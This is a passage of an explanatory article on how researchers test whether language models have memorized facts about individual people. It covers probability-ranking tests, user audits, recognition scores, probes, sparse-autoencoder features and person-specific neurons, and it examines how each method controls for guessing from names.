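Facts are easier to score than faces or styles because the tester can look up the right answer instead of using a second network to judge resemblance. Control names matter more for facts that are easier to guess. For example, a first name often indicates a person's gender, but a full date of birth is nearly impossible to guess.

### Ranking the true answer among false ones

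Staufer's method, WikiMem, compares probabilities instead of asking the model questions. It draws on Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and covers 243 kinds of fact, from occupation to blood type. The tester writes a sentence such as "Jane Doe's profession is biologist" and replaces "biologist" with each of 100 values from other people's entries. The tester then compares the sentences' negative log-likelihoods (NLLs), which are lower for sentences to which the model assigns a higher probability.

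The raw numbers would favour common words, since "actor" is a likelier ending than "botanist" whoever the sentence is about. Staufer therefore gives each value *v* a calibrated score for the person *h*:

$$s(h,v) = \big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v)-\text{NLL}(h,v)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h\in S(h)}\big[\text{NLL}(h_0,v)-\text{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is a generic subject, such as "This person", and *S(h)* is a set of names that look like the real one. The first bracket measures how much more likely the model is to produce the value after the real name than after "This person". The second measures the same gain for the similar names, and *α* sets how much of it to subtract. If the true value has the highest score, Staufer counts the fact as memorized. When a person has several true values, such as two occupations, any of them can have the highest score.

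Staufer sets *α* to 1, and at that setting the generic subject drops out. Its NLL appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it doesn't depend on which similar name is in use, so

$$s(h,v) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde h\in S(h)}\big[\text{NLL}(\tilde h,v)\big] - \text{NLL}(h,v)$$

Suppose the NLL is 6 for "This person", 3 for the real name and 5 on average for the similar names. The full formula gives (6 − 3) − (6 − 5) = 2, and the short one gives 5 − 3 = 2. If the generic figure were 9 instead of 6, the score would still be 2, because that figure cancels out and the score only compares the real name with similar names.

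That is the right comparison for isolating one person, but the result depends heavily on which similar names are chosen. Staufer's examples for Jane Doe are "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". "Jane Eod" still suggests an English-speaking woman, while "Enaj Doe" loses most of that, so the average removes only part of what the model can infer from the name itself. A closer misspelling could remove too much, since the model may take it for the real person's name.

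Staufer tested 15 open models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, on facts about 200 people from Wikidata. Half of the people had a high web presence and half a low one, judged by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. The facts were occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship, and sex or gender, each worded in 11 ways. On Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B, the memorization rate was 38.8% for people with a high web presence and 22.4% for those with a low one. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 29.0% and 13.5%.

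It isn't clear exactly what these percentages count. Staufer describes the rate as the share of wordings in which the true value comes first, but also writes that a fact doesn't count if even one wording fails. A birthplace that comes first in 10 of the 11 wordings would contribute 91% under the first rule and nothing under the second. A later paper that adapts the method, *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), describes a third rule, in which the true value has to come first in a majority of wordings.

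When Staufer counted a fact as memorized if any wording succeeded, the rate for the better-known people on LLaMA 3.1-8B rose above 80%. This lenient count may suit a test of whether a fact could ever come out, but it also gives the model 11 chances to guess correctly. With one true value among 101, a random ranking would put it first about 1% of the time in a single wording, and at least once in 11 independent wordings about 10% of the time. The real wordings resemble each other, which would lower that figure, but a model that can narrow the options from the name would do better than random. Scoring invented people by the same rule would show how much of the 80% comes from guessing.

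Staufer also measures how clearly the true value wins. The *lead margin* Δ\* is its score minus the best false value's score, and the strength is

$$z^* = \frac{\Delta^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the margins between each candidate and its nearest competitor. Strength rose with model size, from 2.73 in the smallest Pythia model to 3.77 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. The number of memorized facts did not rise as consistently. For the lesser-known people, the 70-billion-parameter model had a rate of 18.7%, lower than the 22.4% of its smaller relative.

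The rate for sex or gender was low, and it fell almost to zero in LLaMA 3.1-8B after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Staufer suspects that developers added safety constraints. Both results may also be effects of the correction, because the models may mostly infer gender from names, and the comparison with similar names removes some of that inference.

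Adding other true facts about the person to the sentence, such as citizenship and birthplace, also lowered the rates. Staufer thinks the extra detail makes more continuations plausible. But if the same facts were added for the similar names, the model could guess just as well for them, which would reduce the real name's advantage.

### Adapting the test for closed models

WikiMem needs the probability of a sentence the tester has written. Commercial chat services at best give the probabilities of words the model itself produces, so for their tool, LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), Staufer and Morehouse turned each sentence into a fragment for the model to complete.

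To test whether a model has learned Harry Potter's residence, LMP2 sends it "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" and tells it to output only the corrected last word or words. "Ho" is the start of the true answer, Hogwarts. LMP2 also sends the sentence with 20 random two-letter endings, such as "Po" and "Wu". It uses five wordings of the sentence, which makes 105 queries for a fact with one true value. LMP2 ranks the returned words by how often they appear and, where the service provides it, by their probability. It also calculates a confidence score, which is high when one word dominates.

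LMP2 corrects for the model's predictions about "This person", but its published description doesn't include WikiMem's correction for similar names. In the example above, the true value would score 3 instead of 2. The extra point comes from the kind of name, but LMP2 would count it as an association with the individual.

To check the method, Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3, on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They made the invented names by recombining common first names and surnames from different origins. Confidence was higher for the famous people in every model, though the gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B.

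This comparison is uneven. Invented people have no true answers, so their queries presumably contained only random letters, while about one in twelve queries about the famous people contained the start of a correct answer. That could make the answers about famous people more consistent even if the model knew nothing about them.

A model can also give wrong answers with high confidence. Several models kept answering "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for phone numbers. For a person's accounts on websites, average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2% of the selected answers were right.

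Dates of birth give better evidence that the models knew the famous people. At least 83% of the dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 selected matched the true ones, and a blind guess at a full date would be right less than once in 35,000 tries. The scoring accepted partial answers and answers with an embedding close to that of the true value, so some matches may have been near misses, but guessing from a name couldn't produce anything like that rate.

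### Hair colour, languages and blue eyes

Staufer and Morehouse then had 303 residents of 19 EU countries test what GPT-4o associated with their own names. Each participant chose three of 50 features, entered the true values and judged whether the model's top answer was correct. The top answer was correct in 45% of cases overall, and in at least 60% of cases for 11 of the features. The last column of the table lists possible ways a model could answer correctly without having learned about the person.

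| Feature | People who chose it | Correct | Possible basis for a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94.4% | First name |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 87.5% | Almost everyone's answer is zero |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 83.6% | Most people are heterosexual |
| Native language | 56 | 76.8% | Origin of the name |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72.2% | Few options, which vary by region |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72.1% | Few options, which vary by region |
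| Facial hair | 14 | 71.4% | Gender and few options |
| Awards received | 3 | 66.7% | Too few people to tell |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63.3% | Origin of the name, and English |
| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62.1% | Origin of the name |
| Educated at | 10 | 60.0% | Country suggested by the name |

The list partly reflects what people chose to test. In an earlier survey of 155 EU residents, participants said they would be most worried about a model producing their phone number, residence or medical condition. But only four tested their phone number and nine a medical condition, and GPT-4o got none of these right. Participants felt that 87% of the answers they received did not violate their privacy, but 72% still wanted to be able to have what models generate about them erased or corrected.

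Staufer and Morehouse found that GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for less common answers, including blue eyes. If the model had simply given the most common answer each time, such as "brown" for eye colour, it would have been wrong for everyone without brown eyes. They conclude that this pattern is hard to reconcile with naive guessing, although they can't rule out that the model relied on cues in the names.

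Name cues seem able to produce that pattern. Brown is the most common eye colour worldwide, but blue eyes are common in much of Europe, and the study had many participants from Poland and Portugal. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 have Polish names (30 with blue eyes, 20 with brown) and 50 have Portuguese names (10 with blue eyes, 40 with brown). A model that answers "blue" for every Polish name and "brown" for every Portuguese one is right for 70 of the 100. It is right for 75% of the blue-eyed people and 67% of the brown-eyed ones, even though brown is the majority colour and the model has no information about any of them beyond their names.

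Other results from the study also point towards guessing. Accuracy was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% among those who thought it didn't. Accuracy was no higher for rare names (45.6%) than for common ones (50.0%), although a rare name should make it easier to recall facts about the right person.

The main evidence for recall is that accuracy was 60.8% for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. But this comparison mixes facts that are easy to guess with facts that are hard to guess. Gender is easy to guess and usually online. Of the people who tested their occupation, which is harder to guess, 83% said it was online, but GPT-4o was right for only 7%. The tool favors one-word answers, so it may have missed some job titles, but the result gives little reason to think that GPT-4o had learned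 facts about these people.

### Two letters of the answer

Two letters can be enough to identify an answer when only a few are possible. "Fe" identifies "female", and for eye colour, "bl" suggests blue and "br" suggests brown. LMP2 builds its random endings to contain at least one vowel each, so "bl", "br" and "gr" can only come from the participant's true answer. For native language, "Po" could begin either Polish or Portuguese, but the surname will usually show which.

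Five such queries out of 105 could be enough to decide the result. If the model's answers tend to fit the letters it receives, the random endings will produce many different words, while the true ending will produce the same word in all five wordings. That word can then come first with only a few votes.

Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of random endings between 0 and 50 for the famous people, and the memorization rate stayed between 53.0% and 54.1%. They concluded that 20 endings are enough. But with no random endings, every query contains the start of the right answer, so the result also suggests that the random endings do little to offset the hint. An experiment that left out the true letters and sent only random ones would be more informative.

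The hint doesn't always lead to a correct answer. Most people are right-handed, so most of the 17 participants who tested their handedness probably supplied the letters "ri", but GPT-4o was correct for only one of them. For height, two digits would usually leave about ten possibilities in centimetres, but it was correct for none of 47 people. The model's habits and the format of the answer can evidently affect the result more than the hint does, so subtracting a fixed amount from the published scores would not correct for the hint.

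As a control, the tester could invent names that match the participant's country and gender, send them with exactly the same letters, and score the answers against the participant's true values. If the model answered "blue" as often for invented Polish names as for the participant's name, that answer would not be evidence that it had learned the participant's eye color.

In a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) accept that an output alone can't show whether a model memorized a claim, inferred it or guessed it from base rates. They explain that the two-letter method was only a practical way to work with chat services, though some readers had mistaken it for a privacy protection. They also argue that attaching a claim to a named person can cause harm wherever the claim came from. This is a good reason to record guesses as well as knowledge,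 but a guess is still not evidence that the person's data was in the training set.

### Giving credit only for facts that are hard to guess

Another way to deal with guessing is to ignore the easy facts. Li and Shi (2026) do this in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* with a score called NameRank. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, including scientists, athletes, software tools and research papers. For each one, they gave the model a name and a short description, such as "a professor of mathematics at MIT", asked what it knew, and told it to answer "unknown" if it didn't recognize the name.

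Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then compares the answer with a reference text. It gives credit only if the answer contains at least one specific fact that is true of this person, hard to guess, and not implied by the description. The answer "works at MIT" would earn nothing here, while the title of an obscure paper by the professor would. The score for a person or thing *e* is the share of models that earn credit:

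$$\text{NameRank}(e) = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{m=1}^{36}\text{rec}(m,e)$$

where rec is 1 for credit and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 models recognized the name. An open question also has an advantage over a fixed list of facts, because a model that knows somebody's research but not their birthplace can still show that it knows them.

Li and Shi put 41 invented people and things through the same process, and the average score was 0.01. This shows that the judge rarely rewards made-up biographies. Invented papers scored higher, at 0.06, because their descriptive titles made their contents easier to guess.

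Deciding which facts are hard to guess is difficult. Li and Shi had two other models judge a sample of 538 answers again. Claude Opus 4.6 gave credit to 58% and Gemini, the original judge, to 57%, but GPT-5.1 gave credit to only 42%. All three put the groups in the same order, which supports comparisons between groups. For computer science faculty, though, the recognition rate was 58% with Gemini and 28% with GPT-5.1, so whether a model is counted as knowing a particular professor can depend on the judge.

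The result for one person and one model also depends somewhat on how the question is worded. Li and Shi tested 136 names with four wordings. The average for each group hardly changed, but any two wordings gave different verdicts in 9–10% of individual cases. These were mostly names that the model barely recognized, where a clear answer would be most useful.

### Fame and recall

Both WikiMem and NameRank show that models know more about famous people, but NameRank covers a wider range of fame.

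| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Inventors of named machine-learning methods | 0.65 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Authors listed in the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Authors listed in the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

Li and Shi argue that models recognize people mainly through named things they have made, such as a tool or a method, rather than through prizes or job titles. Models often know the thing better than its maker. For example, the software library Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. This fits the idea from the counting studies that a name needs more than a few appearances in the training data. A long author list puts a name in a widely copied document but gives almost no information about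 the person.

The GPT-5 authors also allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI published the system card, a report on the model's testing, in August 2025. Models whose training data ended before then recognized 5% of these authors on average, and models with later data recognized 4%. Li and Shi conclude that appearing in the training data isn't enough for a model to recognize someone, though they can't confirm that every later model trained on the document.

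Public attention predicts recognition well only for some kinds of people. Among those with a Wikipedia article, page views correlated with NameRank at 0.83 for actors and 0.86 for athletes, but at only 0.11 for computer science faculty and 0.05 for less prominent researchers. Citation counts explained about 22% of the variation in NameRank among researchers. So a tester who assumes a model knows nothing about people who get little public attention will often be wrong about specialists.

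News events offer a cleaner measure of attention, because Wikipedia keeps daily page views for each article. For 258 events from 2021 to 2023, Li and Shi found that the highest daily page views explained 34% of the variation in recognition. Adding how long the interest lasted explained only another 4.5 percentage points. They think an intense burst of attention produces more documents that mention the event by name. This is plausible, but they measured readership, not the number of documents in the training data.

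### Asking models how well they know someone

A much simpler approach is to ask models who a person is. The public website In the Weights does this for any name a visitor enters. Two former OpenAI employees, Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson, made the site, according to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*. According to its own explanation, which beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights* reproduces, the site prompts 13 models to identify the person and requests up to ten possible answers, each with a short description and a confidence. It groups similar descriptions and combines the results into a strength score, with a bonus when more models recognize the person. The Decoder reports that the highest score is 996, for names like Mozart and Taylor Swift, and that two of its own journalists scored 175 and 262.

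This procedure doesn't check the descriptions against facts about the person. Agreement between models gives some protection against invented biographies, since different models are unlikely to make up the same unusual detail. But they might easily agree that a stranger with an Indian name is a software engineer. Asking for up to ten answers also encourages models to guess when they don't recognize the name. The site's makers acknowledge that models can invent details and that misspelled or common names often do worse.

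Li and Shi tested self-report more formally. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names drawn from 400 real and 30 invented ones, and asked which name they knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or knew neither. Combining the three models' answers gave a ranking that agreed closely with NameRank (rank correlation 0.83). Averaged self-reports can therefore indicate fairly well how widely known somebody is.

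They seem much worse at showing how much a particular model knows. Among the names a model recognized, its own ranking had almost no correlation with how well it had described them (between −0.09 and 0.04), but the three models' rankings agreed with each other at 0.90 or above. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflect general fame rather than each model's own knowledge.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare the rankings with a score for how much of a reference text each answer covered, and some reference texts are harder to cover than others. Li and Shi themselves warn that this score doesn't reliably measure depth of knowledge across names.

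Other results from the experiment are more favourable to self-report. When a model recognized only one of two real names, it chose that one as the name it knew better in 63–74% of cases, chose the wrong one in 9–14%, and mostly declined to choose in the rest. Across 684 pairs of an invented name and a familiar one, a model chose the invented name only once. When the more famous of two names was the one a model didn't know, the model claimed to know it better in at most 9% of cases. If the models had only been reporting fame, they would have made that mistake much more often.

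Self-report may therefore work better for sorting names into known and unknown than for measuring how much a model knows. That would also explain why the familiarity ratings in Desai and colleagues' study predicted so well which Reddit users Opus 5.5 could identify. But in the pair test, models could decline to choose and always had another name for comparison. When asked about one invented name at a time, as in Wang and Song's study, models sometimes claim to know the person.

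### Models that guess and models that decline

Some models answer nearly every question, while others decline when they are unsure, so two models that know the same amount can score differently on open questions. Suppose each model knows the occupations of 20 out of 100 little-known people. The first guesses for 40 of the other 80 and gets 10 right, while the second guesses for four and gets one right. The first scores 30% and the second scores 21%.

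Among the 36 models in the NameRank study, Li and Shi found one group that often answered "unknown" and another that never declined and always produced a confident-looking biography. Across all the models, about a third of the answers other than "unknown" contained no fact that earned credit. Li and Shi show that scoring answers by their embedding similarity to the reference text would miss many of these failures, because an invented biography of a computer scientist reads much like a real one. The average similarity was 0.88 for answers that earned credit and 0.80 for those that didn't, with a large overlap.

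Strict marking removes most of the reward for guessing, but a model that half-remembers somebody and answers "unknown" still scores zero, just like a model that has never encountered the name. Li and Shi found that newer models recognized more people, even in groups that had been well documented long before any of the models were trained. They attribute this partly to greater ability and partly to greater willingness to commit to an answer, and advise against comparing absolute scores between generations of models.

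WikiMem largely avoids this problem because it ranks every candidate value, whether or not the model would have given an answer. But it needs probabilities that many commercial services don't provide. With a closed model, a tester can ask each question twice, once allowing "unknown" and once requiring a best guess, and do the same for matched control names. If requiring an answer raises accuracy for the real name but not for the controls, the model had learned something that it left out when "unknown" was allowed. If accuracy rises equally for both, the extra correct answers were probably guesses.

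## Looking for a person inside the model

A tester with white-box access can examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*. Later layers compute the answer from these numbers, so any information the model retrieves about a person should appear in them, even if the model then answers "unknown". But every name affects the hidden states, including names the model has never encountered, so the tester has to separate information about the person from the effect of the name itself.

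### Training a probe for one person

To build a probe for Jodie Foster, a tester could write a few hundred sentences about her and a few hundred about other people. The tester runs the model on all of them and saves the hidden state at the last token of each name, because by then the model has read the whole name. A linear classifier then turns each hidden state *h* into a probability that the sentence is about Foster:

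$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function *σ* maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The tester then tries the probe on new sentences.

This probe would almost certainly score close to 100%, but the score would mean very little because all the sentences about Foster contain her name, and the probe could succeed by detecting its spelling. One way to measure how much spelling remains in a layer is to train other probes to recover the neighbouring tokens from a hidden state, as *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) did for two Llama models.

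A probe can also learn the task by itself, with little help from what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model called ELMo. Their *control task* gives each word a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. No rule of language connects a word to its random tag, so a probe can only memorize the pairs. They define

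$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network could memorize almost any labels, so its accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the network's middle layer from 1,000 units to ten, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real tags hardly changed.

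*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this control because random tags don't behave like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is memorization. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents control tasks as the baseline and explains that when selectivity is low, it is unclear what the probe has used.

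The control task has a bigger problem when the probe is for a single person. The task is meant to catch probes that only identify words, but the Foster probe has to identify one name. A probe trained the same way for "Jolie Fuster", the altered name from the face tests, would probably score just as well, so selectivity would be close to zero however much the model knew about Foster.

The test sentences therefore need to separate the person from the name, for example by describing Foster as "the actor who played Clarice Starling". If a probe trained only on sentences with Foster's name responds to this description, but not to similar descriptions of other actors, the model has probably connected the role with her, which would be hard without data about her. A failure is less informative, because the model may know Foster but not that role. The tester should also include other American actors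 of her generation, in case the probe has learned to detect film stars in general. Reworded sentences should be included too, in case it has learned the templates.

If the probe covers many people, the tester can make the comparison with similar people by shuffling the labels among them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this approach for a different problem. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on another. For a probe that predicts whether a model knows someone's birthplace,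 the tester could shuffle the labels among people with the same nationality and profession.

### A feature for recognized names

A probe can find only what the tester has decided to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead produces a long list of candidate features, which researchers then try to interpret. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a small number of parts:

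$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here *x* is a hidden state, each *d<sub>j</sub>* is a direction that the SAE has learned, *a<sub>j</sub>(x)* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a(x)\|_0$$

where *x̂* is the rebuilt hidden state and the second term counts the active features. The penalty *λ* forces the SAE to describe each hidden state with only a few of its thousands of features. This helps because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, while an SAE feature is more likely to correspond to one.

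Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, often with the help of another language model. A feature can be narrow without being about one person. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress that had a feature for people named Katie or Kathryn. A tester who tried that feature on only one Katie might conclude that it was about her.

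Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to look for signs that a model recognizes a name. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model gave at least two correct facts about something, they labelled it known, and if every answer was wrong, they labelled it unknown. They dropped the cases in between. For each SAE feature *j*, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and took the smallest difference among the four types *t*:

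$$s_j = \min_t\,\big(f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}\big)$$

Taking the minimum means a feature scores high only if it works for players, films, cities and songs. A second score with the two terms reversed finds features for unknown names. In the smaller model, the separation improved up to about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top "known" feature responded to LeBron James, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*, while the top "unknown" feature responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". "Unknown" features were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

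The team tested whether the models use these features by changing the features' strength while asking the chat version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question. Raising the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. These changes were about twice the size of a normal hidden state, so the results show that the features can affect the model's answers, but not how much they do so in ordinary use. There is better evidence of that from a further experiment, in which refusals fell sharply after the team edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the "unknown" direction. The effects in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

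The team also found a likely mechanism. Raising the "unknown" feature made later parts of the model draw less on the name when retrieving facts, even when the name was familiar.

These experiments are strong evidence that Gemma has an internal signal for recognition and that the signal affects its answers. But the signal is the same for a basketball player, a city and a film, so it can't contain the facts about any one of them. Two people can activate it equally even if the model knows one person's whole career and only the other's team and birthplace. The signal therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned a particular fact, such as a home address.

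The feature can also be active when the model lacks the relevant fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that separate familiar from unfamiliar names. According to the paper, the model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, may be familiar enough to suppress it even when the model can't answer the question, so the model may make something up.

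The "known" label is also imprecise. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model could guess some facts about a name it doesn't know, or fail to recall the facts they asked for. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* gives an example of the model favouring an answer for an unfamiliar name. Its top completion for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" was basketball, with a probability of 72.8%, and for the invented Michael Batkin it was golf, with 12.1%.

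*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses recognition features in a method for making models forget. If such a method only switched off recognition, a model might not answer questions about a person while still storing the facts.

### Estimating how much a model knows

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, developed a probe that measures how much a model knows about a subject, rather than just whether it recognizes the name. Their method, KEEN, gives the model the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name, then averages the hidden states at the name's last token over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. From this average, a linear probe of the kind described above predicts the share of questions about the named subject that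 the model will answer correctly.

The probe uses a model's hidden state to predict how accurately the model will answer questions about a subject. It was tested on subjects it had not seen, from a set of 3,472 people, places, films and other subjects with about five questions each. Its predictions correlated with the models' real accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. Wikipedia page views, a measure of fame, correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the hidden state contains information about a model's knowledge that fame does not.

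KEEN doesn't fully separate knowledge from generic skill, though, because it learns to predict correct answers, and some of those may be guesses. It may also rely partly on the type of subject named. In Gottesman and Geva's more interpretable version of the probe, words such as "Senator" and "Players" raised the predicted score. Pythia 12B did better than average on politicians and sports teams, so a probe could do fairly well by sorting names into these groups.

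A second experiment shows that the score also rises when a model learns about an individual subject. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. Since the name and its category stayed the same, the rise probably came from the new information. But KEEN estimates only overall accuracy on a subject. Gottesman and Geva explain that it might estimate that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon, but not whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

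The fine-tuning also showed that a model can contain information without using it. For 85 other subjects, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while KEEN scores stayed about the same. When the team took the hidden states for these names from an earlier layer and inserted them near the end of the model, skipping the layers in between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. This showed that the later layers were no longer turning the information into answers.

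A probe can therefore detect information that is present but still mislead testers about what the model will do with it. It might also infer a nationality from traces of a name's spelling that the model itself ignores. To find out what the model uses, a tester has to intervene by changing part of the hidden state while keeping the prompt the same, then check whether the answer changes as expected.

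### Neurons for one person

The clearest sign that a model has learned a person would be a component that responds to that person and nobody else. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reports something close to this in CLIP. Some neurons responded to a particular public figure or character, such as Lady Gaga or Spider-Man, and could do so for photographs, drawings and written names. But CLIP represented most of the people it recognized with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. The Donald Trump neuron also responded weakly to Mike Pence, so even an apparently personal neuron can help represent somebody else.

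Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for similar neurons in language models. They took 200 popular subjects and ran phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each subject, they picked the neuron with the highest stability score:

$$S = \frac{\bar{z}^{\,2}}{\text{std}(z)}$$

Here *z* is the neuron's activity at the last token of the name, measured relative to its activity on 399 general prompts. A neuron with a high score responds strongly and about equally to every phrase. In Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

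The team then multiplied each neuron's activity by a negative number and tested recall. Multiplying the activity of the neuron linked to Barack Obama by −3 reduced recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12, on a scale anchored by the model's answers for unfamiliar names, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect passed the team's specificity checks for 131 of the 200 subjects, including 26 of the 48 in the "people" category, which also contains Thor and King Arthur.

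In a second experiment, they replaced the subject's name in a question with "X" and activated the subject's neuron at that position. They tested 109 questions that Qwen could already answer. The start of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% when another subject's neuron was activated. The team chose the best activation strength for each subject, which makes the result somewhat optimistic but is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The neuron evidently gives the model access to facts about that subject, not just to facts in general.

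This is the best evidence so far of a person-specific component in a language model, but it has weaknesses. Multiplying by −3 sends the opposite signal to later layers instead of just switching the neuron off, so the result shows that the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that recall depends on it. Trump is also a fairly easy comparison for Obama, and Michelle Obama or Joe Biden would be a stricter one.

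The full list of neurons suggests that spelling is still a problem. The method picked the same neuron for Helen of Troy as for Troy, and the same one for Atlético de Madrid as for Madrid. The names in each pair end with the same word, where the method reads the activity. The last word doesn't explain everything, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, and the Obama neuron stayed the same for most misspellings of the name. But a neuron found for someone with a common surname could be responding partly to the surname.

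The results were also much weaker in models from four other families, where only 33 to 40 of the 200 neurons passed the first test. Of those, 23 also passed the second in OLMo, 12 in OpenLLaMA, and five each in Llama and Mistral. If a tester finds no neuron for a person in Llama, that is probably because Llama doesn't store knowledge this way, not because it hasn't learned about the person.

Less famous people may be harder to find in any model. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could reproduce the full name of a frequently mentioned subject from the hidden state of its last token alone, but also needed the surrounding text for less common names. A model might still have learned facts about someone with a less common name without representing that person in any single place.

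### Changing one fact and leaving the rest

Even a neuron that responds reliably to Obama would not show which facts the model has learned about him. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether researchers can find and change one attribute at a time. Its data set covers cities and other subjects, as well as 928 Nobel laureates, each with an award year, birth year, country of birth, field and gender.

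Suppose a method claims to have found where a model represents country of birth. The tester gives the model a sentence about Albert Einstein's birthplace and replaces that part of the hidden state with the matching part from a sentence about Toni Morrison. The answer should change from Germany to the United States. If the tester makes the same replacement while asking for Einstein's field, the answer should still be physics and not literature. RAVEL scores the two requirements as

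$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

*Cause* is how often the target attribute changes to the other subject's value, and *Iso* is how often the remaining attributes stay the same. The table shows Llama 2 7B's scores as percentages, averaged over all subject types.

| Method | New subjects | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
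| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Directions trained to change the target (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions also trained to leave the rest alone (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A method that changed nothing would score about 50, because its *Iso* score would be nearly perfect and its *Cause* score would be close to zero. On new subjects, the SAE and the linear probe did no better than that, and the best method scored only about ten points higher. Some attributes also seem to be linked inside the model. For cities, none of the methods trained with labels could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. If the same is true of people, changing how a model represents someone's nationality may also change its answers about their native language.

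Intervening doesn't rule out guessing either. Llama might represent the physicist Hideki Yukawa's country of birth as Japan because its training data included information about him, or because his name is Japanese. Swapping the value would change the answer in both cases, so the tester would still need control names. White-box access shows where a value is and whether the model uses it, but not where the value came from.

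### How reliable the tools are now

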